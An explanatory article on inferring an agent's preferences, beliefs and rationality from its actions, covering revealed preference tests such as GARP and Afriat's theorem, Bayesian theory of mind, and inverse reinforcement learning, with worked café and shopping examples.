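# Inferring Agents' Preferences and Rationality from Their Observed Actions

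## What an observer has to work out from an agent's actions

Inferring preferences from actions means working out what an agent wants, and how well it pursues it, from what it does. The agent may be a person, an animal, a robot or a language model. The observer may be an economist with sales records, an infant watching a hand reach for a toy, or a computer program that tracks a driver. The observer sees the agent's behaviour and usually its surroundings, but not its wants, beliefs or skill, and many combinations of these can produce the same behaviour. Economists have studied this problem as revealed preference, computer scientists as inverse reinforcement learning, and psychologists as theory of mind.

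A person leaves home to buy coffee. Café A is 2 minutes away, café B is 6 minutes away, and each minute of walking reduces the trip's value to her by 1 unit. She walks to B. If she knows both cafés and chooses perfectly, B must be worth at least 4 units more to her than A to make up for the 4 extra minutes of walking. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) gives almost the same example. A colleague who walks past the free coffee machine in the office to a fancy café three blocks away probably cares a good deal about coffee.

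An observer can safely conclude from her walk to B that she values it more than A only if she knows both cafés and chooses perfectly. She may never have heard of A, or she may have walked to B out of habit because she used to live next door to it. She may also have chosen badly, in which case B may be worth no more to her than A.

### States, rewards and planners

The standard description of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP). *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) identifies the MDP as the framework shared by economists and computer scientists who infer preferences from choices. An MDP consists of the states an agent can be in, the actions available in each state, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, and a reward for each action in each state. In the café case, the states are "at home", "at A" and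 "at B". From home she can walk to A or B, and she is certain to reach the café she chooses. The reward function represents what she wants as numbers, with costs counted as negative reward. Walking to A gives a reward of v(A) − 2 and walking to B gives v(B) − 6, where v is the value of the coffee.

A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. A walker's policy might be "from home, always walk to B" or "from home, walk to B nine mornings in ten". One morning's walk is a small sample of the walker's policy.

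To compare actions whose effects arrive later, an agent needs Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a state is the total future reward to expect from taking that action and acting well afterwards. Rawat and Rust set out the usual recursion:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the immediate reward, the sum runs over the possible next states s′, the maximum picks the best next action a′, and γ is a discount factor that shrinks later rewards. If nothing of interest happens after the coffee, the second term is zero and the Q-values are v(A) − 2 and v(B) − 6. A perfect chooser takes the larger, so her walk implies v(B) − 6 ≥ v(A) − 2, or v(B) − v(A) ≥ 4. This is only a lower bound on the difference, so v(B) = 10 and v(A) = 6 fit it, and so do v(B) = 100 and v(A) = 3.

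The second term matters when she has somewhere to go after getting coffee. Suppose her office is 1 minute beyond B and 5 minutes from A. The whole trip then takes 7 minutes by either route, so the same walk to B implies only that she likes B at least as much as A. An observer who ignored the office would mistake the advantage of B's location for a preference for its coffee.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) defines an agent's planner as the function that takes its reward function and returns its policy. The planner contains all the agent's rationality and biases. For example, a perfect planner returns the policy of choosing the action with the highest Q-value, while a purely habitual planner returns "walk to B" regardless of the rewards for the two coffees.

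The observer can only assume how the agent's planner turns wants and beliefs into actions. This assumption is a forward model. Inference runs the forward model backwards, from actions to the beliefs, goals and desires behind them, so Ho and Griffiths (2021) call the result an inverse model in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*.

### Running the forward model backwards

Bayes' rule does the reversing. It tells an observer how far to shift belief between rival explanations after seeing some evidence:

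P(wants, beliefs, rationality | actions) ∝ P(actions | wants, beliefs, rationality) × P(wants, beliefs, rationality)

The term on the left is the posterior, the probability of an explanation given the actions. The first term on the right, which comes from the forward model, is the probability of these actions if the explanation were true. The last term is the prior, the probability of the explanation before the observer saw anything. The sign ∝ means "proportional to"; dividing by the total over all explanations makes the posteriors add up to 1. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) computes a single posterior over an agent's utilities, beliefs, bias towards immediate rewards and tendency to err.

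Some invented numbers show the rule at work on the café case.

| Explanation | Prior | Chance of walking to B | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is worth 5 units more; she knows both cafés and usually chooses well | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Equal worth; she does not know of A | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Equal worth; she walks to B from habit | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Equal worth; she knows both cafés and usually chooses well | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.14 |

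The walk more than doubles the probability of a strong preference for B, from 0.20 to 0.43, but more than half the probability remains on explanations in which she does not prefer B at all. The top three rows keep their old proportions of 2 to 1 to 1 because the walk was equally likely under each. Watching her take the same walk every morning for a month would all but rule out the bottom row and leave the other three at roughly 50, 25 and 25 percent. More walks would not help distinguish those three, but seeing her stop to read A's menu would, because it would rule out ignorance.

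When an agent acts over many steps, the forward model becomes a chain. In *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025), the agent starts with a goal, updates its beliefs from what it observes, and picks an action based on both. The action changes the state of the world, and the cycle repeats. The observer multiplies the probabilities along the chain and sums the results over every sequence of states the world could have gone through. Like most such models, this one makes good actions more probable than poor ones, but not certain.

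### Four questions behind one walk

An observer may want to know which goal the agent is pursuing now, what it prefers in general, what it believes, or how well it acts. These are separate questions. For example, the woman may be heading for B this morning because a friend is waiting there, even though she prefers A on other days.

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, distinguish current goals, which depend on the situation, from general preferences, which hold across situations. They open with a woman who walks down a street, pauses, turns and runs the other way. She may be acting erratically on the way to a single goal, she may have changed her mind, or she may have finished an errand, such as posting a letter, and set off for her next goal. They built a model for each explanation and compared all three with human judgments of animated figures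 moving through simple mazes.

An observer who assumes enough errands can explain every detour in any path, so a good fit proves little. A recurring detour is better evidence of an errand. A man who passes the same shop on his way home from the office, from the doctor and from a meeting across town, however far out of his way it is, almost certainly means to go there. In one experiment, 23 participants watched up to four paths through a maze and then judged which of two routes the figure would take from a new starting point. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.96 with the predictions of a model that allowed for an intermediate stop, 0.54 with those of a model with changing goals, and about zero with those of a model with a single fixed goal. The mazes were tiny, and the instructions described the figures as intelligent aliens, so the result concerns people who already assume the agent has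 a purpose.

An observer also has to work out what an agent believes, because the thing the agent wants may be nowhere in sight. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, showed people a hungry student who leaves his office and can see a Korean food truck. He walks past it and round a building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. Participants judged that he most wanted Mexican food and had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building, although it had not come to campus that day. This conclusion is impossible in a model that assumes the student always knows where the trucks are. In such a model the detour can only be a mistake, because a student who knew what was behind the building would have had no reason to look.

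A strong desire can also lead an agent to the same action as a confident belief. In Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum's *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2011), a student named Harold crosses campus on a Sunday to a library that turns out to be closed. He may have wanted a book and wrongly thought the library was open, or he may have been nearly sure it was closed but needed the book badly enough to try. If the effort of the trip equals 9 units of value, the trip is worth making for a book worth 10 units when he thinks the library is 90 percent likely to be open, and for a book worth 90 when he thinks it is 10 percent likely. An observer cannot tell from the walk alone which explanation is right. The time of the trip can help, since desperation is a better explanation at midnight on a Saturday than at noon on a Tuesday. If he is carrying a book due tomorrow, he may know that the library is closed and be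 heading for the night drop box.

Children and adults infer how competent others are, among other things, according to *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, a review of research on commonsense psychology. An observer who assumes that agents plan efficiently has decided how competent they are before seeing them act. Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016), in *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, object that people often act from habit, repeating what was rewarded in the past without making a new plan.

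Each answer leans on the other three, and the café case is small enough to show how:

- If she knows both cafés, chooses perfectly and is after nothing but coffee, she prefers B by at least 4 units.
- If she chooses perfectly, likes both coffees equally and is after nothing else, she does not know of A, or wrongly believes it is closed.
- If she knows both cafés, likes them equally and chooses perfectly, something other than coffee drew her to B, and it was worth at least 4 units to her.
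- If she knows both cafés, likes them equally and is after nothing else, she chose badly and lost 4 units.

Armstrong and Mindermann show formally that the probability of a policy given a reward function is a sum over all possible planners, each weighted by its prior probability. An observer cannot calculate it without those priors. They also prove that a general preference for simpler explanations does not supply the missing assumption about planners.

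### Who asks, and why

Economists want to know how people would respond to a policy no government has tried, and whether it would leave them better off. Psychologists want to know how people interpret one another's actions so quickly and from so little evidence. People who build robots and assistants need machines that can work out what a person wants in order to help. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) named two uses for a recovered reward function: learning a skill from a demonstrator and finding out what a natural system is optimising. People who assess AI systems treat the system itself as the agent and try to infer its aims and competence from its choices.

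An agent may act differently if it expects the observer to use what it infers. Alon and colleagues simulate a buyer who picks one of two fruits while a seller watches, infers the buyer's tastes and then sets prices for the next sale. A naive buyer takes the fruit with the best balance of taste and distance, which reveals those tastes. A buyer who foresees the seller's inference also considers the coming price, so the choice reveals less about what the buyer likes. A more sophisticated seller reinterprets the choice or gives it less weight. Similarly, if the owner of café B raised prices for customers who had walked past café A, some of them might start going to A.

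### Predicting an action and explaining it

An observer can predict where the woman will go tomorrow without knowing what she wants. She went to B on the last thirty mornings, so she will probably go to B again. In both of the fields they survey, Rawat and Rust distinguish modelling behaviour alone from inferring the preferences behind it. Some economists summarise behaviour statistically, while others estimate preferences. In machine learning, imitation learning copies a policy, while inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function.

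Given enough data, the summary often predicts behavior better in familiar situations. Ho and Griffiths describe contests to predict how people choose between pairs of gambles. With 90 pairs to learn from, models built on psychological theory generally beat off-the-shelf machine learning. With more than 10,000 pairs, a neural network with no built-in theory of choice outperformed all the existing psychological theories, although a mixture of those theories did equally well with far less data.

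An explanation is more useful than a copied rule when the surroundings change. Suppose roadworks lengthen the walk to B from 6 minutes to 12. The copied rule still gives "walk to B". If B is worth 5 units more to her than A, but the walk there now reduces her reward by 10 units more than the walk to A, she will go to A. If she does not know of A, she will keep walking to B until somebody tells her about it. The observer can work this out without having seen her behaviour during roadworks, by keeping the same reward function and beliefs, putting in the new walking time and recomputing the policy. A policy depends on both what the agent wants and the layout of its world, so it goes out of date when the layout changes. For this reason, Ng and Russell called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", in a passage quoted in The Gradient's *Learning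 from humans*.

Rawat and Rust describe a similar real case from Denmark, which has long taxed new cars so heavily, and with so little variation, that past data could hardly show what a lower tax would do. Economists estimated what Danish drivers want from their cars and simulated the market under other tax rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on fuel could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon emissions. On a larger scale, a model fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips inferred how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

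An explanation of an agent's behaviour can predict well in familiar circumstances and still be wrong, and only a correct explanation carries over to new ones. Evans and colleagues mention a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model that attributes the smoking to a liking for cigarettes will predict tomorrow's behaviour very well but get the person's values wrong. The error may become apparent only when circumstances change, for instance when a clinic offers help with quitting and the smoker accepts it.

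## Testing whether choices fit any stable preferences

An observer can check whether an agent's choices fit any stable preferences before trying to infer what those preferences are. Economists do this with revealed preference, which takes a purchase as evidence that the buyer likes what she bought at least as much as anything else she could have afforded. If her purchases contradict one another under this assumption, she can't have been choosing perfectly according to stable preferences. The observer then has to add error, bias or changing tastes to the forward model.

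The American economist Paul Samuelson introduced the idea in 1938. Economists then explained demand by assuming that people maximise utility, a numerical measure of how much they like things, which nobody could observe. In *A note on the pure theory of consumers' behaviour*, Samuelson complained that even the most modern analysis showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept". He proposed instead a rule about purchases alone, now called the weak axiom of revealed preference: if a buyer takes bundle x when she could have afforded a different bundle y, she never takes y when she could have afforded x.

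### Two shopping trips

Suppose only two goods are for sale and a buyer has 10 units of money on each of two trips. The bundle (2, 4) means 2 of the first good and 4 of the second.

| Trip | Prices | Bundle she buys | Its cost | Cost of the other trip's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | (2, 4) | 10 | 8 |
| 2 | (2, 1) | (4, 2) | 10 | 8 |

On trip 1 she could have bought (4, 2) and spent the remaining 2 units on more of both goods. If more is always better, (2, 4) must be strictly better for her than (4, 2). By the same reasoning, trip 2 implies that (4, 2) is strictly better than (2, 4), so no utility function can fit both choices.

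Testing whether purchases fit stable preferences requires the assumption that more is better. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* that without it, any set of purchases fits a buyer who is indifferent between all bundles.

The weak axiom compares purchases two at a time, so it misses longer contradictions. Suppose a buyer has 2 units of money on each of three trips. She buys an apple when apples cost 2, bananas 1 and cherries 3. She buys a banana when bananas cost 2, cherries 1 and apples 3, and a cherry when cherries cost 2, apples 1 and bananas 3. Her purchases reveal that she prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples. No two of them break the weak axiom, because on each trip she couldn't afford the fruit that cost 3. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out such cycles at any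 length. It forbids any chain of purchases in which each bundle cost at least as much as the next one would have on the same trip, and the last cost strictly more than the first would have.

### What Afriat's theorem constructs

Anyone who maximises a utility function that rises with every good must satisfy GARP. Afriat proved the converse in *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data*, a 1964 discussion paper published in 1967: if a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP, some such utility function fits all of them. According to *Afriat's Theorem and Samuelson's 'Eternal Darkness'* (Polisson and Renou, 2016), he was the first to give necessary and sufficient conditions for a finite data set to be consistent with utility maximisation.

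The proof turns the question into arithmetic. Write p · x for the cost of bundle x at prices p. The purchases fit a utility function exactly when there are numbers u and positive numbers λ, one of each per trip, such that for every pair of trips s and t:

u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t p_t · (x_s − x_t)

Here u_t is the utility of the bundle bought on trip t, and λ_t is the utility that one more unit of money would have brought on that trip. Under the inequality, the utility of bundle s can exceed that of bundle t by at most λ_t times the extra money bundle s would have cost on trip t. If bundle s would have cost less than bundle t on that trip, it must have lower utility.

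For the two trips above, the inequalities are u₂ ≤ u₁ − 2λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 2λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive.

Now take a buyer who chooses (6, 2) on trip 1 and (2, 6) on trip 2. Each bundle costs 10 and would have cost 14 on the other trip. The inequalities become u₂ ≤ u₁ + 4λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ + 4λ₂, and u₁ = u₂ = 10 with λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 solves them. Afriat's formula then builds a utility function by taking, for any bundle x, the lowest of the limits that the trips place on it:

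U(x) = the minimum over all trips t of u_t + λ_t p_t · (x − x_t)

With these numbers, the utility of a units of the first good and b units of the second is the smaller of a + 2b and 2a + b. On trip 1 this bundle costs a + 2b, so nothing she can afford has a utility above 10, and (6, 2) reaches 10. Likewise, (2, 6) reaches the highest utility she can afford on trip 2.

Other solutions work equally well. With u₂ = 12 she prefers (2, 6), and with u₁ = 12 and u₂ = 10 she prefers (6, 2). Her purchases pass the test, but an observer cannot tell which bundle she prefers.

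### Afriat's efficiency index

One inconsistent choice in a long record is enough to violate GARP. Afriat later proposed the critical cost efficiency index, which measures how badly a set of purchases fails the test. To compute it, an economist counts a purchase as evidence that the buyer preferred the chosen bundle to another only if the other bundle would have cost no more than a fraction e of what the buyer spent. Lowering e first discards the comparisons in which the two bundles were closest in cost. The index is the highest e at which no contradiction remains.

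In the two-trip example, the rejected bundle cost 8 out of a budget of 10 each time. At any e above 0.8, both comparisons count and contradict each other. At 0.8, the reduced budget of 8 exactly covers the other bundle, so each purchase shows only that she likes what she bought at least as much. She may like the two equally, so the contradiction disappears and her index is 0.8.

Economists often describe an index of 0.8 as wasting 20 percent of one's income. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, objects that a buyer wastes money only if she could have reached some goal for less, and that this goal cannot be utility when no utility function fits her choices. Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, give the phrase a precise meaning, which the example illustrates. If the buyer likes (4, 2)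 at least as much as (2, 4), she could have been as well off on trip 1 for 8 units instead of 10. If she likes (2, 4) at least as much as (4, 2), she could have saved the same amount on trip 2. So whatever her tastes, she could have saved 20 percent on at least one trip without being worse off. Under some tastes, she could not have saved more than that on either trip. The utility function constructed above, which gives both of her bundles a utility of 8, is one example.

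This does not mean that she wasted 20 percent of all her money. If (2, 4) is her favourite, she may have chosen perfectly on trip 1 and overspent by about 2 units on trip 2, which is 10 percent of the total. Echenique also gives an example with an index of 0.8 in which the buyer could have got the same two bundles for 35 percent less by buying each on the other trip. Echenique, Polisson and Quah agree on the narrower wording, and Echenique recommends that applied economists adopt it.

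The index remains the most common measure of how close choices come to perfect rationality, according to *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026).

### Scoring 1,182 Dutch adults

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, used the index to score 1,182 members of a Dutch household panel. In each of 25 rounds, a participant chose a position on a straight line on a graph, which set how many points went into a blue account and how many into a red one. The slope of the line determined how many red points the participant gave up for each extra blue one. The computer then drew one of the accounts with equal probability, and only its points counted. At the end, the computer picked one round at random and paid 25 euro cents for each point that counted in it.

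The average score was 0.881. In their online appendix, Choi and colleagues report that 22.8 percent of participants never violated GARP and 45.2 percent scored above 0.95, a threshold the economist Hal Varian suggested, though they note that there is no natural cut-off. To remove the contradictions, older participants' budgets had to be cut by 5.1 percentage points more than younger participants' budgets, and low-income participants' budgets by 3.3 points more than those of high-income participants.

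Higher scores were also associated with greater wealth. In a main sample of 517 households, Choi and colleagues found that a household had about 18 percent more wealth if the person managing its finances scored one standard deviation higher, holding income, education, occupation and family structure constant. Adding past income or attitudes to risk hardly changed the estimate. They conclude that the test captures a general ability to make decisions. But this is only a correlation, and the size of the effect is uncertain because wealth was self-reported and the sample was small.

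### Could a random chooser pass?

A high score is little evidence of stable preferences if people choosing at random would get one too. Suppose someone picks a random point on each of the two budget lines in the shopping example. She contradicts herself only if she could also have afforded each bundle on the other trip. Each bundle has a one in three chance of being affordable on the other trip, so the chance that both are is one in nine, and she passes the test 89 percent of the time.

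If she had 25 units of money on trip 2 instead of 10, she would always pass the test, because the two budget lines would no longer cross and nothing she could buy by spending all 25 units would have been affordable on trip 1. A household whose income rises every year while relative prices barely move could pass for this reason alone. A test's power is its ability to catch people who are not maximising anything, and here it depends on how often the budgets cross.

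Choi and colleagues gave each participant 25 random budget lines, which makes 300 pairs of choices to compare. To measure the power of their test, they used Stephen Bronars's method and simulated 25,000 people choosing at random. All of the simulated people violated GARP, and their average score was 0.659. More than half of the Dutch participants scored above 0.925, but only about 5 percent of the simulated people did, so chance does not explain the Dutch scores.

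### Objections and replies

A consistent chooser may be acting on a false belief. Someone who wrongly thinks the computer always draws blue could put every point in the blue account in all 25 rounds and get a perfect consistency score. This is a poor strategy when the odds are equal, because it means buying only blue points even when red ones are cheaper. Choi and colleagues accept that consistency is necessary but not sufficient for good decisions, so they devised a stricter check. Because the two accounts were equally likely to pay, swapping their colours should make no difference. They therefore added a mirror image of each person's 25 choices and scored all 50 together, and the average score fell from 0.881 to 0.733. They could do this because they had set the odds themselves. An economist with only supermarket receipts has no similar way to tell whether a buyer is wrong about which brand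 is healthier.

Someone who chooses inconsistently may not have made a mistake. The buyer in the two-trip example may have had guests on the second trip, or her tastes may have changed. Echenique notes that sufficiently unstable tastes can explain any data, so an observer who allows them freely can't test whether choices fit stable preferences. Researchers usually respond by testing choices made close together. Tastes are less likely to change over 25 rounds of one experiment than over years of grocery shopping, although participants can still misclick, and some follow simple rules that produce contradictory choices.

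Unstable tastes also make it hard to rank people with the index. Echenique imagines Alice, who acts on one set of tastes in nine periods out of ten, and Bob, who switches between two sets every period. Both score 0.8 because the index reflects the size of a contradiction, not how often it occurs. The Houtman–Maks index, which is the largest share of a person's choices that satisfy GARP together, separates them, with 0.9 for Alice and 0.5 for Bob. However, it discards a choice entirely even when the violation is tiny. The choice of index mattered little in the Dutch data, where Choi and colleagues got similar results from both.

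The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen questioned the step from choice to welfare. In *Rational Fools* (1977), he argued that people sometimes act from commitment, choosing what they think is right even though they expect to be worse off for it. His *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) adds the case of a polite guest who leaves the last apple in the bowl but takes one when there are two. Her choices break the weak axiom because she picks nothing over an apple in the first case and an apple over nothing in the second. An economist can reply that taking the last apple and taking one of two are different options, and that her choices are consistent when described that way. Economists have to use this reply sparingly, because an observer who may redescribe every option can make any choices consistent.

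Economists can answer the point about commitment by giving up only the claim that choices show what makes people better off. A utility function that fits past choices may still predict new ones, whatever the motive behind them. Economists would then need other evidence to show that people are better off with what they chose.

### Testing a machine for a purpose

Afriat's theorem can be applied to agents other than shoppers. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) applies it to an enemy radar tracking a group of drones. The drones' operator wants to know whether the radar is maximising some utility and, if so, which one. Each drone's manoeuvres set the "price" of watching it, the shares of time the radar spends on the drones form the bundle, and the radar's limited capacity is the budget.

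In this form of inverse reinforcement learning, Krishnamurthy's observer first tests whether any utility function fits the agent's choices, then computes the whole set of those that do. The standard kind assumes that the agent acts optimally in a sequential task. Krishnamurthy's observer also chooses the prices instead of watching passively.

A set of utility functions is often enough for a useful prediction. Suppose the consistent buyer who chose (6, 2) and (2, 6) now has 8 units of money and both prices are 1. Choosing (7, 1) would show that she likes it at least as much as (6, 2), which also costs 8. That would contradict her choice on trip 1, when she took (6, 2) even though (7, 1) would have cost only 9. By the same reasoning, the observer can predict that she will take between 2 and 6 of each good, without knowing which utility function is hers.

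Measurement error complicates the test, because an observer who misreads the radar's response may see a contradiction that is not there. Krishnamurthy handles this by adding some slack, T, to Afriat's inequalities:

u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t [p_t · (x_s − x_t) + T]

The observer finds the smallest T for which the inequalities have a solution. For the inconsistent buyer this is 2, the amount by which each rejected bundle was cheaper. The observer then simulates the measurement error many times and records the largest false saving it creates between any two purchases in each simulation. If error alone produces a saving of more than 2 in 30 percent of the simulations, it may explain the contradiction, and the observer keeps the hypothesis that the buyer maximises utility. If only 1 percent of the simulations produce such a saving, the observer rejects the hypothesis.

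Krishnamurthy proves that an observer who rejects only when this percentage is at or below a chosen level, such as 5 percent, will wrongly reject a true maximiser no more often than that. This is because, if the agent's true choices fit a utility function, the slack that her measured choices need cannot exceed the largest false saving created by the actual errors. The guarantee requires knowing how the errors are distributed. The test also differs from random utility models, which put the randomness in the agent's choices rather than in the observer's measurements.

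The opposite mistake is to accept an agent that is not maximising anything, which is again a problem of power. Here the observer can reduce that risk, because the drones set the prices. Krishnamurthy's algorithm starts from arbitrary manoeuvres, estimates how often agents that violate GARP would pass, and adjusts the manoeuvres step by step to lower that rate. The radar, like the fruit buyer who hides her tastes from the seller, can make its utility function harder to identify. It does this by giving up a little performance and choosing responses that only barely satisfy Afriat's inequalities.

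Krishnamurthy also extends the test to agents with imperfect information. Such an agent decides how much effort to put into learning the state of the world, sees a noisy signal, updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and picks the action with the highest expected utility. The observer knows the true state but not what the agent saw. The observer compares the agent's actions across at least two settings with different rewards to check whether any combination of utility function and cost of information fits them. An agent can often act on mistaken beliefs and still pass this test, as long as it used its signals correctly and looking harder would not have been worth the effort.

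## Recovering a reward function from optimal behaviour

Afriat's theorem builds a utility function from a shopper's purchases. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) similarly infers a reward function for an agent whose actions have later consequences, such as a driver choosing a lane. Control theorists studied the problem first. According to Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Rudolf Kalman asked in 1964 whether an observer could work out from an optimal controller's actions what costs it minimises. Ng and Russell gave the problem its usual modern form in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

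In that form, the observer knows everything about the MDP, including the discount factor γ, except its rewards. The observer also knows the agent's whole policy, assumes that it is optimal, and tries to find the rewards that would make it optimal. In the simplest version, the reward R(s) depends only on the agent's current state.

### The Ng–Russell inequality

A policy is optimal if the agent could never gain by taking a different action once and then returning to the policy. Taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards is worth:

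R(s) + γ Σ P_a(s, s′) V(s′)

Here P_a(s, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and V(s′) is the total discounted reward the agent will collect by following its policy from s′. R(s) is the same whichever action the agent takes, so it drops out of the comparison. The policy is therefore optimal exactly when, in every state, the action it chooses leads to states whose average value is at least as high as for any other action. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the result this way.

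With the transition probabilities in a matrix that has one row per state, the condition becomes P_π V ≥ P_a V, where P_π holds the probabilities under the agent's policy. The values also satisfy V = R + γP_π V, which rearranges to V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. Substituting this for V gives Ng and Russell's inequality:

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a

The inequality is easiest to read from right to left. R lists the reward in each state. The inverse matrix gives how often the agent will visit each state under its policy, with later visits weighted less, so multiplying it by R gives the value of every state. The first bracket is the difference between where the agent's own action leads and where action a would lead. The inequality must hold in every row, that is, for every state.

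### Solving a three-state example

Suppose a street has café A at one end, a woman's home in the middle and café B at the other end. At each step she walks one place towards A or B. If she is already at the café she chooses, she stays there. The discount factor is ½. An observer sees that she always walks towards B and stays there once she arrives.

The inverse matrix for this policy is small enough to work out by counting visits:

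| Starting place | Discounted visits to A | To home | To B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Home | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 2 |

If she starts at home, for example, she is there now and at B on every later step, and those later steps count as ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1 visit to B. Multiplying the visit counts by the unknown rewards gives V(A) = R(A) + ½R(home) + ½R(B), V(home) = R(home) + R(B) and V(B) = 2R(B).

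Each place then supplies one inequality:

- At A she walks home instead of staying, so V(home) ≥ V(A), which simplifies to R(A) ≤ ½[R(home) + R(B)].
- At home she walks to B instead of A, so V(B) ≥ V(A), which simplifies to R(A) ≤ ½[3R(B) − R(home)].
- At B she stays instead of walking home, so V(B) ≥ V(home), which simplifies to R(B) ≥ R(home).

The second inequality follows from the other two, so the observer has learned only that B is at least as good as home and that A is no better than the average of home and B.

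### Why many rewards fit

All the rewards in this table satisfy the inequalities. The last column gives her best action from home if roadworks close the path between home and B.

| Reward at A, home and B | How it differs from the first row | If the path to B closes |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 10 | | Walk to A |
| 9, 5, 15 | 5 added everywhere | Walk to A |
| 8, 0, 20 | Doubled | Walk to A |
| −4, 0, 10 | A is worse than home | Stay at home |
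| 0, 0, 0 | No preferences | Anything |

A reward of zero everywhere fits every policy in every environment, because an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes can't make a mistake. Economists rule out the indifferent shopper by assuming that more is better, but IRL has no equivalent assumption. Some policies fit only an indifferent agent. If the woman stayed at A when she was there, walked from home to B, and walked from B back home, then A would have to be at least as good a place to be as home, home at least as good as B, and B at least as good as A. GARP forbids this kind of cycle, and only equal rewards satisfy all three conditions.

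Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by a positive number, doesn't change which behaviour is optimal. Adding 5 to every reward raises the value of every place by 10, so no comparison changes. Doubling the rewards doubles both sides of each comparison. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two reward functions on states lead to the same optimal policies in every possible environment exactly when one is a rescaled and shifted copy of the other. They compare choosing between such copies to choosing units, and suggest rescaling every reward function to run from 0 to 1.

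Scale does matter once somebody adds another reward in fixed units. If a friend paid the woman 1.5 units for each step she spent at A, she would stay at A under the rewards 4, 0, 10 but still leave for B under 8, 0, 20. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies an agent that has lasting preferences and receives a known reward for each new task. In this setting, two sets of preferences are interchangeable only if they differ by a constant.

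The first and fourth rows differ in a real way about what she wants. This difference does not affect her behaviour while the path to B is open, so watching her for longer on the same street would not show which row is correct.

### Potential shaping

A further ambiguity appears when rewards can depend on the agent's moves as well as its location. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that optimal policies stay the same under potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from s to s′, where the potential Φ assigns any number to each state. Over a long path the extra terms are −Φ(s₀) + γΦ(s₁) − γΦ(s₁) + γ²Φ(s₂) and so on, and everything cancels except −Φ(s₀). The agent cannot change where it starts, so the extra reward gives it no reason to act differently.

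With the rewards 0, 0, 10 and a potential of 12 at A and zero elsewhere, she now gains 6 by walking from home to A, loses 6 for each step she stays there, and loses 12 when she leaves. If she walks to A and straight back, the loss of 12 comes one step later and is worth 6 after discounting, so it cancels the gain. She still does best by always walking towards B.

An observer who recovers this reward function might wrongly think she enjoys walking to A. If the observer treats the 6 as a reward for arriving at A, they will still predict her behaviour correctly on any layout of the street. But if they treat it as a reward for the action "walk towards A from home", the prediction can fail. Suppose roadworks block the path between home and A, so that this action leaves her at home. Under the recovered rewards, she could then collect 6 on every step by walking into the barrier, for a total of 12,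 while going to B is worth only 10. The observer would predict that she keeps walking into the barrier forever, although under her true rewards she walks to B.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) catalogues changes to a reward function that leave optimal behaviour the same. One of them, S′-redistribution, changes the rewards for the possible outcomes of an action but keeps their average the same under the current transition probabilities. It can also assign any reward to a move that is currently impossible, such as jumping from A to B. These changes can alter optimal behaviour if the transition probabilities change, for example if the jump from A to B becomes possible.

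### Picking one reward by maximum margin

Ng and Russell's own remedy was to choose the reward function that maximises the sum, over all states, of the gap between the value of the observed action and that of the next best one. They limit the size of each reward, since otherwise the gaps could grow without bound, and subtract a penalty of λ for each unit of reward, positive or negative. The penalty favours reward functions that are nonzero in only a few states. The problem can be written as a linear program, which standard software solves quickly.

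In the street example the gaps add up to 3R(B) − 2R(A) − R(home). If rewards must lie between −10 and 10, the answer depends on λ:

| Penalty λ | Chosen reward at A, home and B |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | −10, −10, 10 |
| Between 1 and 2 | −10, 0, 10 |
| Between 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 10 |
| Above 3 | 0, 0, 0 |

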